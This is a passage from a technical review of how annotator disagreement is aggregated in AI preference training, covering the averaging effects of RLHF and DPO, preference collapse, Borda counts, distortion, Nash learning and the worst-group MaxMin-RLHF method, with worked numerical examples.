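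Raters disagreed in 85.3% of cases, counting any difference on the five-point scale, even between "agree" and "strongly agree". Three people choosing at random would differ 96% of the time, so the figure shows that disagreement was common but doesn't measure how far apart the raters were.

Some of the disagreement was related to demographics. The odds of a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower for men than for women. The odds of a higher rating for emotional awareness were 44% higher for Black than for White participants, and 27% higher for conservatives than for liberals. But only seven of the 70 demographic differences that Ali and colleagues estimated were statistically significant. Three or four would be expected by chance, though several of the seven were too strong to be easily explained that way. Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities.

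The team then used DPO to train seven open models on the toxicity ratings, treating disagreement in five ways. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers from 0 to 1.

| Treatment of disagreement | What enters the dataset | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all ratings | Every rating, separately | −0.242 |
| Average | The mean, rounded to the nearest point | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | The most common rating | −0.158 |
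| Random selection | One person's rating | −0.146 |
| Full consensus | Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority vote did, a difference of 0.084 in toxicity score. Changing whose ratings the models learned from had a smaller effect, with models trained on women's ratings scoring 0.035 lower than models trained on men's. Keeping the full five-point scale also reduced toxicity 22% more than converting the ratings to yes or no.

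The amount of data is one possible explanation for the 53%. Keeping everything gives 5,475 toxicity ratings, while majority vote gives at most 1,761 labels and full consensus only about 260. Ali and colleagues used equal numbers of ratings to compare demographic groups, but they don't report doing so here. A shortage of data may well explain why full consensus did so badly, but it explains the majority vote result poorly, because averaging also leaves one label per answer and did almost as well as keeping everything.

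Ties are a more likely explanation. With five possible ratings, three raters often all choose different ones. According to the extended version of the paper (2025), the researchers broke such ties at random, so many "majority" labels were one person's rating. That would explain why majority vote barely beat random selection. With more raters or only two options, majority vote might have done better.

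The results are also compatible with disagreement being mostly error. If all three ratings of an answer are noisy measurements of the same thing, their average is more accurate than any one of them, and keeping all three gives the model the same information as the average. The experiment is therefore good evidence against discarding ratings, but weaker evidence that the discarded ratings expressed a minority's values.

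The AI judge is less likely to explain the difference. The same judge scored all five versions, so a general tendency to score too high or too low would cancel out. Two human experts agreed with 85% of the scores they checked, though they checked only 50 answers. However, GPT-4o-mini applied a single definition of toxicity, so the experiment doesn't show whether any particular group would find the answers less toxic.

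This matters more when the judge's scores are used to compare groups. Models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher for emotional awareness than models trained on Black participants' ratings. That may simply be because GPT-4o-mini rates emotional awareness more as the White participants do.

### When the minority is mistaken, and when experts differ

Kraus and Kroll object to a blanket rule of keeping every rating, because all annotation contains some error. They distinguish *noise*, which hides the correct label, from *signal*, which reflects real differences between people. If annotators disagree about how often a name appears in a document, someone has miscounted. If they disagree about whether a remark is sexist, they may be drawing on different experiences and beliefs, and no instructions could fully settle it. But even then, some annotators will be tired or have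 misunderstood the task. Kraus and Kroll recommend short tasks, training and small pilot studies to reduce such errors before interpreting the remaining disagreement.

Some DICES annotators clearly misunderstood the task. They were supposed to judge only the chatbot's replies, but Oesterling and colleagues found that they regularly flagged conversations in which the user had said something harmful and the chatbot had responded safely. A developer who preserved these flags as a minority viewpoint would train a model to treat polite refusals as unsafe.

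Other flags came from gaps in the instructions. Some annotators thought a chatbot should object to a harmful remark instead of changing the subject. Others disliked follow-up questions that invited the user to say more. The experts who supplied the reference labels considered both kinds of reply safe. The developer could write a clearer rule, but would have to choose between the annotators' standard and the experts'.

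Disagreement can also come from professional outlook. Jafari and colleagues asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. After 90 minutes of training, the psychiatrists scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, including correctness, empathy and potential harm. Only about 27% of the variation in scores came from differences between the replies. The rest came from differences between the psychiatrists and from measurement error.

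One criterion was whether a reply made the chatbot's limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, and explained in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The first gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that the second gave a 4, and averaging those two scores gives a 3, which matches neither standard.

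The two raters were following consistent rules, so rating more carefully would not have made them agree. Balancing the panel by age or ethnicity probably wouldn't help either, because they disagreed about what a chatbot should do. But only one person held each outlook, so we can't tell from the study how common any of them is among psychiatrists.

Annotators agreed less about replies on suicidal thoughts than about replies on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Filtering out examples with low agreement would therefore tend to remove those where a bad reply could do the most harm.

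### Telling a slip from a settled view

The number of votes for each label can't separate error from a minority view. Asking the same person the same question again can help, as can checking whether members of a group agree with each other more than with everyone else. The table compares two pools that both flag an answer 20% of the time. In the first, every annotator flags it by accident one time in five, while in the second, one group always flags it and nobody else does.

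| | Everyone slips 20% of the time | A 20% group always flags |
|---|---|---|
| Share of votes that are flags | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that two random annotators agree | 68% | 68% |
| Chance that someone who flagged the answer flags it again | 20% | 100% |
| Chance that two members of the group agree | 68% | 100% |

The first two rows are the same for both cases, so a vote count or an agreement score for the whole pool can't distinguish the cases, but the last two rows can.

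Real results will fall between these extremes, and both measurements have limitations. People may remember their first answer and repeat it. Someone who misunderstood the instructions will misunderstand them again, so consistency rules out a slip but not a misunderstanding. To detect one, a developer has to ask annotators for their reasons, as Jafari and colleagues did, or work out which rule they are following, as Oesterling and colleagues did.

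Agreement within groups depends on choosing the right groups. Ali and colleagues measured it for toxicity ratings with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Alpha was 0.38 among men and among women, 0.44 among Black and 0.35 among White participants, and 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives. People in the same demographic group therefore still disagreed a lot. Some of that disagreement is probably error, and some may come from shared preferences that cut across these categories. A developer who treated women's ratings as a single viewpoint would override the views of many women.

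### Soft labels, per-annotator models and juries

The simplest way to keep disagreement in the training data is a *soft label*, which records the share of annotators who chose each option. If two of three people call a post hateful and one calls it offensive, the model learns to give those labels probabilities of 67% and 33%. With the usual training loss, this has the same effect as training on each vote as a separate example.

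A *per-annotator model* instead learns to predict each person's label. It processes the text in layers shared by all annotators, which make up most of the network, and has a separate output for each annotator. Muhumuza and colleagues compared both methods with majority labels on HateXplain, using BERT, a small language model. Their per-annotator model had outputs for 106 people and averaged them to reach a decision.

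| Training method | Accuracy on undisputed posts | Accuracy on disputed posts | Disputed posts where the model sided with a minority annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80% | 58% | 29% |
| Soft labels | 80% | 58% | 31% |
| Per-annotator outputs | 83% | 55% | 31% |

Neither alternative did better on disputed posts. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that developers can't fix the problem after annotation and should instead change how they collect labels, for example by replacing the choice between "hateful" and "offensive" with a graded scale of harm.

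But the test counts the majority label as correct. If two annotators call a post offensive and one calls it hateful, a model that answers "hateful" is marked wrong, so a method that represented minorities better could score worse. The researchers also acknowledge that averaging 106 outputs can hide minority predictions that the model has learned. The alternatives did lower the models' confidence. On posts that divided annotators between hateful and offensive, the model trained on majority labels had an average confidence of 71% when it was wrong, compared with 65% for soft labels and 50% for per-annotator outputs. A developer could use low confidence to identify such posts and send them to a person.

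Per-annotator models also need a lot of data from each person. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, mention one emotion dataset in which annotators labelled from 3 to 4,800 examples each, and a hate-speech dataset with more than 8,000 annotators. They propose clustering annotators who tend to agree and modelling each cluster instead. The method compares every pair of annotators on the items both have labelled and uses no other information about them, so it could find a minority defined by shared preferences that no demographic survey would reveal.

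In tests on 40 datasets in 18 languages, clustering annotators improved accuracy over both majority labels and models of individual annotators. But Belay and colleagues also scored the models against majority labels, so the improvement doesn't show that minority views were preserved. They based the number of clusters on the smallest number of annotators per item, often three, rather than on the number of viewpoints in the data. For example, the method sorted 11 annotators of Nigerian Pidgin posts into three clusters of three, three and five. It then settled disagreements within each cluster by majority vote, so an annotator whose views nobody shared would still be outvoted.

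*Jury learning*, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, also predicts individual annotators' labels, but lets the developer choose whose predictions count. For posts about women, for instance, a developer could fill half the seats on a simulated jury with women. Munir and colleagues report that changing the jury's composition altered 14% of toxicity decisions.

A jury makes the developer state whose judgements count, but it doesn't by itself protect a minority. Under majority vote, the others can outvote a group that holds two or three of the twelve seats. To change the outcome, the developer has to give the group more seats than its share of the population, and justify doing so. Jury learning also requires demographic information about annotators and enough labels from each group to predict its members' judgements. HateXplain and many other datasets lack the demographic information.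 For hate speech, collecting the labels means asking people to read abuse aimed at their own community. Muhumuza and colleagues argue that developers who do this should at least pay properly, warn people about the content, let them opt in and offer mental-health support.

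## What happens to a minority when one reward model is trained on everyone's choices?

A minority can lose most of its influence during training even if the developer keeps every annotator's vote as a separate preference pair, with no majority vote or agreement filter. It can lose influence first when the reward model averages the groups' choices, and again when the policy moves towards the highest score.

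### Two losses in one example

Take one prompt with two answers, A and B. Group $u$ supplies a share $\eta(u)$ of the votes, and its members choose A with probability $p_u$. In a large dataset, A therefore wins with frequency

$$\bar p = \sum_u \eta(u)\,p_u .$$

If the reward model predicts that A wins with probability $q$, its average loss on the pair is $-\bar p\log q-(1-\bar p)\log(1-q)$. This loss is smallest at $q=\bar p$, so the fitted probability is the mean of the groups' probabilities, weighted by their shares of the data. Chakraborty and colleagues derive this result for any number of groups. The loss depends on the groups only through this mean, so collecting more votes in the same proportions doesn't help the model tell the groups apart.

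If 80% of the votes come from a majority that chooses A over B nine times in ten, and 20% from a minority that chooses A one time in ten, the pooled probability of choosing A is $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=0.74$, and the reward gap in favour of A is $\ln(0.74/0.26)\approx1.05$. A reward model trained on the majority alone would put A ahead by 2.20, and one trained on the minority alone would put B ahead by the same amount.

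The policy step then multiplies that gap by $1/\beta$. The table varies the minority's share and assumes a starting model that gives each answer half the time.

| Minority's share of votes | Pooled probability of A | Reward gap | Policy gives A, β = 1 | Policy gives A, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 82% | over 99.9999% |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 74% | 99.997% |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 58% | 96.2% |
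| 49% | 50.8% | 0.03 | 50.8% | 57.9% |

With a 20% minority and β = 1, the policy gives B 26% of the time. This exceeds the minority's share because the majority sometimes chooses B too, contributing 8 of the 26 points. Because of the averaging, neither group gets the policy it would have chosen for itself, but the policy still reproduces the votes. At β = 0.1, it gives B about once in 35,000 answers. The reward model is the same in both cases, so the policy step alone causes the drop. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) describes the effect as raising the population's preferences to the 10th or 100th power, which corresponds to a β of 0.1 or 0.01.

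The two losses need different fixes. A larger β reduces the winner-take-all effect but doesn't change the averaging. Training a separate reward model for each group would remove the averaging, but the developer would still have to decide how much weight a single policy should give each group.

Few people are in the majority on everything. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that the harm compounds for users who are in the minority on formality, level of detail and style at once. If 20% of people were in the minority on each of the three, and these preferences were independent, 0.8% would be in the minority on all three and 49% on at least one.

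### Preference collapse

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use the term *preference collapse* for the extreme form of the second loss, where the policy almost entirely disregards a minority's preference. They show that this can happen even if the reward model represents people's choices perfectly. For example, if 51% prefer A and a developer maximises the reward with no KL penalty, the policy gives A every time.

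The penalty prevents this but adds another bias. Under the RLHF solution, the trained policy's odds of giving A over B are the starting model's odds multiplied by $e^{(r(A)-r(B))/\beta}$. These odds match the votes only if β is 1 and the starting model has no preference between the answers. With β = 1 and a pooled vote of 74% for A, a starting model that gives A 99% of the time becomes a policy that gives A 99.6% of the time. If the starting model instead gives B 99% of the time, the trained policy gives A only 2.8% of the time, so the majority rarely gets its preferred answer. Lowering β to 0.1 would raise A to 99.7%, but the minority's preferred answer would then almost disappear. A developer who adjusts β is therefore choosing between the starting model's bias and an exaggerated version of the vote.

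Xiao and colleagues checked how lopsided starting models are by drawing pairs of answers from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The starting model's relative probability for one answer over the other was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. The researchers suggest length as one cause. A model generates text in small pieces, and an answer's probability is the product of the pieces' probabilities, so a long answer is usually far less probable than a short one. This weakens the link to minorities, because a common opinion can be worded in countless ways, each of which may be very improbable.

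The proposed remedy replaces the KL penalty with a reward for variety, the term $-\log\pi(y\mid x)$. The best policy then gives each answer in proportion to $e^{r(x,y)}$, so in the example it gives answer A 74% of the time, regardless of the starting model's probabilities. In practice, the first version produced poor text, including one reply that repeated the word "thank" hundreds of times, because nothing kept the model close to normal language. A second version applies the new term only to answers that are reasonably likely under the starting model. With β = 1, it brought the policy closer to the reward model's preferences than ordinary RLHF did, reducing a measure of the mismatch from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT.

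That measure compares the policy with a pooled reward model, so the experiment doesn't show that any group of people got answers it liked better. Xiao and colleagues also concede that a β below 1 isn't always a distortion. Real reward models fit the votes imperfectly, and a lower β can correct for learned gaps that are too small. Stopping training early keeps a policy from reaching the extremes in the table, but it doesn't change the target of training.

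### The lower bound, and what "impossibility" means

Chakraborty and colleagues try to say how much a group must lose. They compare the pooled policy with the policy that RLHF would produce from the group's own reward model, and call the difference the *alignment gap*:

$$\text{Gap}(u)=F_u(\pi_u)-F_u(\pi_{\text{RLHF}})$$

Here $F_u$ is the RLHF objective with group $u$'s reward, $\pi_u$ is the policy that maximises it, and $\pi_{\text{RLHF}}$ is the pooled policy. Their theorem is that

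$$\text{Gap}(u)\;\ge\;c\,\epsilon\,\big(1-\eta(u)\big),\qquad c=\frac{\lambda_\psi}{64\,L_\pi\,(\beta D)^2}.$$

The important part is $\epsilon(1-\eta(u))$. The distinctiveness $\epsilon$ is how much further group $u$'s choices lie from those of some comparison group than any other group's do, and $1-\eta(u)$ is the share of the data that comes from everyone else. A group's guaranteed minimum loss therefore rises as its preferences become more unusual and falls as its share of the data grows. The factor $c$ depends on β and on the models, through $D$, $\lambda_\psi$ and $L_\pi$. $D$ limits the size of the numerical features that represent an answer, $\lambda_\psi$ measures how varied those features are, and $L_\pi$ is one divided by the smallest probability that the policy gives any answer.

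With two groups, the important term is the distance between a group's own probability and the pooled probability. In the 80–20 example, the minority's probability is 0.1 and the majority's is 0.9, so $\epsilon=0.8$. The term is $0.8\times0.8=0.64$ for the minority and $0.8\times0.2=0.16$ for the majority, which are the distances from the pooled probability of 0.74 to 0.1 and 0.9.

The proof uses this distance to derive a lower bound on the difference between the pooled reward model and the group's own, and then a lower bound on the difference between policies. The last step squares the difference between reward models, so $\epsilon(1-\eta(u))$ should be squared too, but the printed theorem omits the square. Since the term is below 1, squaring it makes the guaranteed loss smaller.

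The impossibility result from Chakraborty and colleagues is weaker than its name suggests. It proves that a single policy trained on pooled data can't be the best possible policy for a group with distinctive preferences. That is true of *any* single policy when groups want different answers, including one designed to protect the worst-served group. The theorem does not prove that the minority loses much. A language model gives most long texts a tiny probability, which makes $L_\pi$ enormous and the minimum loss the theorem guarantees close to zero. The "minority" in the proof is the group with the most unusual preferences, and it could be large.

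### How quickly accuracy falls

To measure the loss directly, the same researchers had GPT-4 simulate two groups of annotators. One group preferred answers that an elementary school pupil could understand, and the other preferred answers that only a PhD student in the field could follow. The researchers then trained a single reward model on different mixtures of the two groups' preferences.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Average of the two |
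|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 60.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 58.8% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 56.8% |

The reward model's accuracy on the minority's choices fell by 21.6 points when the minority's share dropped from a half to a third, and by only another 6.8 points as its share fell to one in eleven. At all three unequal ratios, the model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than chance.

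A developer could easily miss this because a test set usually has the same mixture of groups as the training data, while the last column weights both groups equally. At 10:1, the overall accuracy on such a test set would be $(10\times71.6+42.0)/11=68.9\%$, slightly higher than the balanced model's 68.6%.

Chakraborty and colleagues also trained policies and had GPT-4 judge, from each group's point of view, whether the answers beat those of the model before training. At 10:1, the minority's win rate was 45%, against 55% for the majority. In two other pairs of groups, one that disagreed about brevity and one about friendliness, the minority's win rates were 46% and 45%. With only 50 test prompts, one result of 45% could be chance, but three similar results suggest more strongly that preference training left the minority slightly worse off than no preference training. The simulated groups had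 opposite tastes by design, so real minorities, who share many preferences with the majority, would probably lose less.

Averaging does not fully explain these results. In the team's film-review test, the group that wanted positive sentiment supplied 80% of the preference pairs and the group that wanted brevity supplied 20%. A short positive review would have pleased both groups. Under the averaging formula, it should beat a long positive review about 60% of the time, because the majority would split evenly and the minority would all prefer the short one. But the trained model wrote positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. Something other than conflict between the groups, such as imperfect optimisation, must have contributed.

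Pooling can fail even when no group outnumbers the others. A more recent experiment shows this, although the paper interprets its results differently. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 raters who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers, and collected 971 comparisons. A single reward model trained on all the comparisons matched one group's choices 56.2% of the time and the other two groups' 41.2% and 40.3%. The researchers then sorted the raters into three clusters and trained a separate reward model for each. Accuracy rose to between 63.5% and 73.1%, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups shrank from 15.9 to 9.6 points.

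Gopinadh and colleagues attribute the original difference to a majority dominating two minorities, but each group had 20 raters. They label the group with the highest accuracy "majority", and its size can't explain why it did best. The clusters may have been unequal in size, but the paper doesn't report their sizes.

The difference between groups may also be partly chance. A quarter of the raters were held back for testing. That leaves about 80 comparisons per group, if they were evenly divided, and a margin of error of roughly 11 points on each group's accuracy. The simulated raters also followed their group's preference only 80–85% of the time, although the paper describes the setting as "noise-free".

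The pooled model's overall accuracy was 46.9%, no better than guessing, which suggests that it found no useful compromise among three conflicting standards. A large reward model might have done better, because this one was a simple logistic regression on fixed numerical summaries of the text. The team also didn't train a policy. The experiment supports the conclusion that equal representation in the data doesn't guarantee that a pooled model will serve anyone well.

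### More than two answers: the Borda count

The averaging formula is exact for one pair of answers. With three or more answers, a single set of scores usually can't reproduce all the pooled probabilities. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A's lead over C must equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C, but the leads implied by the pooled probabilities may not add up this way.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which compromise the reward model makes. It ranks answers by their *Borda count*, named after a voting rule:

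$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal A}p(a\succ b)$$

Here $\mathcal A$ is the set of possible answers and $p(a\succ b)$ is the pooled probability that $a$ beats $b$, so the Borda count is an answer's average win rate. The reward model ranks answers by Borda count because the loss is lowest when each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, and predicted wins rise with an answer's score. This result assumes unlimited data, a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score, and annotators who see every pair equally often.

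The Borda count can pick a different winner from majority rule. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time but always beats C, so it averages 70% and gets the highest score, even though most annotators prefer A to both other answers. If C were not in the dataset, A would win.

Here C might be a clumsier version of B that only gives B some easy wins, which helps the minority. If C had been a clumsier version of A, the majority's favourite would have gained instead. The second case is probably more common, because language models tend to produce many variations on the same prevailing view. The choice of answers to compare can therefore shift influence between groups even if the annotators and their preferences stay the same.

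### One set of weights for many questions

A reward model also has to generalise, because it can't learn a separate score for every possible answer. A group's votes on one question therefore affect the scores of answers to other questions. A simple model of machine ethics shows how this affects a minority.

The Moral Machine, an online experiment, asked people whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used 18 million such choices by 1.3 million people. Its system describes each outcome by a list of features, $\mathbf x$, such as the number and ages of the people harmed. It learns a list of weights, $\boldsymbol\theta$, for each respondent, and scores an outcome by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. It averages the weights across respondents to decide for everyone.

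Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed this averaging for two groups whose members agree among themselves. With a minority share of $\alpha$, the combined weights point in the direction of

$$\boldsymbol\theta_C\propto\alpha\,\boldsymbol\theta_{\text{min}}+(1-\alpha)\,\boldsymbol\theta_{\text{maj}}.$$

Each group's weights have the same overall length, so only their directions differ. If every direction of difference between two outcomes is equally likely, the groups disagree about a fraction of cases equal to the angle between their weights divided by 180°. The minority wins a share of those disputes equal to the angle between the combined weights and the majority's, divided by the angle between the two groups. For a 20% minority, this gives:

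| Angle between the groups | Cases on which they disagree | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 19.6% |
| 90° | 50% | 15.6% |
| 150° | 83% | 6.0% |

The minority always wins less than its 20% share, and it wins less the more it disagrees with the majority. With a single reward model, it can still win cases where the majority is nearly indifferent, whereas it would always lose under a separate majority vote on each case. Some methods bring a group's influence closer to its share, but they require a different rule for combining preferences.

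These figures assume that people report their preferences honestly. If people know roughly what others want, the majority can exaggerate its differences from the minority until the average exactly matches the majority's true preference. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever the two groups' strategies are stable, meaning that neither group could gain by changing only its own. The Borda count also gives voters reasons to misreport. Paid annotators usually have neither the information nor the motive to do so, but the problem could matter for a company that trains on feedback from the public.

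Standard RLHF pools choices instead of averaging people's weights, so these percentages don't carry over to it directly. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) is closer to RLHF because it uses a single model trained on combined Moral Machine data. In 84% of rounds, the model made the same decision as approval voting, which picks the option with the most supporters. It agreed less often with five rules designed to give groups proportional influence. The study therefore found that a model trained on real people's judgements tilted towards the majority, although those judgements were about car accidents rather than chatbot answers.

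### Comparisons hide how much people care

A comparison also leaves out how strongly someone prefers an answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US government grant for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which saves most users a moment but may deprive a few of the chance to go to college.

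Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grant and 20% gain 10. Mentioning it would raise the average benefit by $0.2\times10-0.8\times1=1.2$ units, yet it loses the vote by four to one. The votes would be the same if the 20% gained only 1 unit, in which case leaving it out would be better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method of learning from anonymous comparisons can always rank answers by average benefit, even with unlimited data. The ranking is correct if people's departures from the average are random and follow the same pattern for every answer. The grant example does not meet that condition, because a particular group cares about the grant far more than everyone else. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that a developer who favoured whoever felt most strongly could end up serving extremists.

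They propose a way to at least detect such disagreements. Their reward model estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score, and the range should be wide where people's standards differ. They tested it on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. When the model was trained on only one half of the data, the answers themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in scores for one half and 77% for the other. The figure fell to 53% for the combined data, which correctly indicated that something was missing.

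An ordinary reward model trained only on harmlessness scored the unsafe answer higher for 4% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot, while one trained on the combined data for both standards did so for 25%. Scoring each answer by the bottom of its estimated range reduced this to 13%. That rule gives more weight to a minority's strong objection, whether or not the objection is reasonable. The "groups" in the test were two sets of labelling instructions, which differ more sharply than most groups of people do.

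### Distortion: how far RLHF can miss the average

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage from hidden intensity. They set fairness between groups aside and ask whether RLHF achieves high *welfare*, the average utility that people get from the answers. A method's *distortion* is

$$\text{distortion}=\max_{\text{populations}}\;\frac{\text{welfare of the best allowed policy}}{\text{welfare of the policy the method produces}}.$$

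A method with a distortion of 1 always finds the best policy, and one with a distortion of 3 achieves only a third of the possible welfare in the worst case.

In Gölz and colleagues' model, each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma\big(\kappa(u(x)-u(y))\big)$. A larger $\kappa$ makes people more likely to choose the answer with higher utility. (The paper calls it β, but it is unrelated to the KL penalty.) People who barely care choose almost at random, so votes now carry some information about the intensity of preferences, which keeps the distortion finite. The information is incomplete because the logistic curve flattens out. Doubling a weak preference nearly doubles its effect on how someone votes, but doubling a strong one hardly changes the vote.

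Suppose that $\kappa=5$ and that 4.8% of people have a utility of 1 for answer A and 0 for every other answer. The remaining 95.2% have a utility of 0 for A and 0.02 for each of the others. The large group's slight preference and the small group's strong one cancel out exactly, so every pair of answers splits 50–50 and the votes don't distinguish A from the rest. Yet A's average utility is 0.048 and every other answer's is 0.019, so A is about 2.5 times as good. With many answers to choose from, any method that uses one comparison per person will almost always fail to pick A.

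This example gives a minimum distortion for every such method:

$$\Delta(\kappa)=\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

When the developer can move the policy any distance from the starting model, RLHF's distortion is at most $\Delta(\kappa)^2$. It is always greater than $\Delta(\kappa)$, and for large $\kappa$ it is at least about $\kappa$, twice the minimum. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

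| $\kappa$ | Chance of choosing one's favourite when utilities differ by 1 | Minimum for any method, $\Delta(\kappa)$ | Upper limit for RLHF, $\Delta(\kappa)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

In practice, training penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model, and the upper limit on distortion then no longer holds. RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with $\kappa$, and it has no limit if some pairs of answers are compared much more often than others. In Gölz and colleagues' example, almost everyone loves answer C, mildly likes A and gets nothing from B, while a tiny minority loves only B. Most comparisons involve C, and because of the minority, B beats C slightly more often than A does. The reward model therefore scores B above A. If the starting model almost never gives C, the penalty keeps C rare,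 and the policy gives B to nearly everyone.

In that case the minority gets its favourite and the majority loses. Distortion can hurt either side, so high distortion does not by itself show that RLHF favours majorities. These results are also worst cases. The exponential result requires a dataset whose answers differ greatly from the starting model's, and it is unknown whether RLHF would do as badly if the two matched.

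### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash learning from human feedback* avoids the single score that causes some of these problems. It trains a model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and then looks for a policy that no rival can beat:

$$\pi_{\text{Nash}}=\arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

$P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the probability that a random annotator prefers an answer from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$, and both policies must stay close to the starting model. The game is symmetric, so annotators prefer the Nash policy's answer at least half the time against every allowed rival. Suppose three equal groups rank three answers, from best to worst, as ABC, BCA and CAB. Each answer then loses to another by two to one, and without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the Nash policy gives each answer a third of the time.

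Gölz and colleagues prove that the Nash policy's distortion is exactly $\Delta(\kappa)$, the lowest possible. The Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons with any allowed policy, including the one with the highest welfare. A policy whose welfare was too far below the best couldn't do this, because the logistic curve lies between two straight lines that limit how much win rates and average utilities can diverge. The guarantee holds for any starting model and any choice of comparison pairs. Gölz and colleagues also extend it to the usual form of the method, which has a KL penalty instead of a fixed limit. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that the comparison is then with the best policy that moves no further from the starting model than the Nash policy does.

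A method can improve worst-case welfare without treating minorities better. With only two answers and no penalty, the Nash policy always gives the majority's answer, so in the 80–20 example it never gives the minority's. In the Borda example, 60% rank the answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. The Nash policy gives A, the minority's last choice, because a majority prefers A to each of the other answers. RLHF favours B, which is the minority's first choice.

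Distortion doesn't reflect this difference because it is calculated from the average over everyone. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that Nash learning's guarantee doesn't extend to subgroups, and examines whether one policy could satisfy such a guarantee for many overlapping groups at once. Training a separate policy for every combination of groups quickly becomes impractical, because ten overlapping groups could produce 1,024 combinations, many with too few comparisons to learn from.

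## Can training protect the worst-served group?

A developer can aim training at whichever group is doing worst instead of at the average. The *worst-group criterion* judges a model by its result for the worst-served group. Applied to RLHF, it asks for the policy

$$\pi_{\text{MaxMin}}=\arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{u}\,F_u(\pi)$$

Here $F_u(\pi)$ is the RLHF objective with group $u$'s own reward model in place of the pooled one. The inner minimum is the value for the group that does worst under a given policy. The outer maximum selects the policy that makes this lowest value as high as possible.

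Chakraborty and colleagues proposed this objective after proving that one pooled policy can't be ideal for a group with distinctive preferences. They took the idea from the egalitarian rule in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*, the economist Amartya Sen's book on how a society can combine its members' preferences. Under this rule, a society should raise the lowest utility of any individual as far as it can. Even a large gain for everyone else doesn't count if the worst-off person gets no benefit. Sen also discussed a version that breaks ties by comparing the second-worst-off people, then the third, but the training methods described here use the simple form.

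The rule protects less when a developer applies it to groups, because $F_u$ is an average over a group's members and over all prompts. A poorly served person gets no protection if their group does well on average. A group that agrees with everyone about recipes and spreadsheets can also have a high average even if it loses every dispute about religion.

A group's size, however, no longer matters. In the 80–20 example, the majority chooses answer A nine times in ten and the minority chooses B nine times in ten. Suppose each group scores its preferred answer 1.1 and the other −1.1, and the starting model gives each answer half the time. The worst-group policy then also gives each answer half the time, because giving either answer more often would hurt the group that prefers the other. The result would be the same if the minority supplied 1% of the votes, because the formula doesn't include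 the groups' shares.

### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty and colleagues built MaxMin-RLHF on this objective. A developer can use it without knowing the groups in advance, but needs a record of who made each comparison and has to choose the number of groups. The method starts with one reward model per group and sorts the annotators by *expectation-maximization*, a procedure that alternates between two steps.

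The first step assigns each annotator $h$ to the reward model that best explains that person's choices:

$$u(h)=\arg\max_{u}\prod_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in D_h}\sigma\big(r_u(x,y_w)-r_u(x,y_l)\big)$$

$D_h$ is the set of comparisons the annotator made. Suppose the annotator made three, and the first reward model gives their choices probabilities of 90%, 80% and 40%, while the second gives them 50%, 60% and 70%. The products are 0.288 and 0.210, so the annotator joins the first group. The second step refits each reward model on the choices of the annotators assigned to it, using the usual loss. A different model may now fit some annotators better, so the two steps repeat until the groups stop changing.

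Policy training also runs in rounds. In each round, the algorithm scores the current policy with each group's reward model and picks the group with the lowest score. It then updates the policy to raise that score, keeping the usual KL penalty. If another group then has the lowest score, the next round updates the policy for that group.

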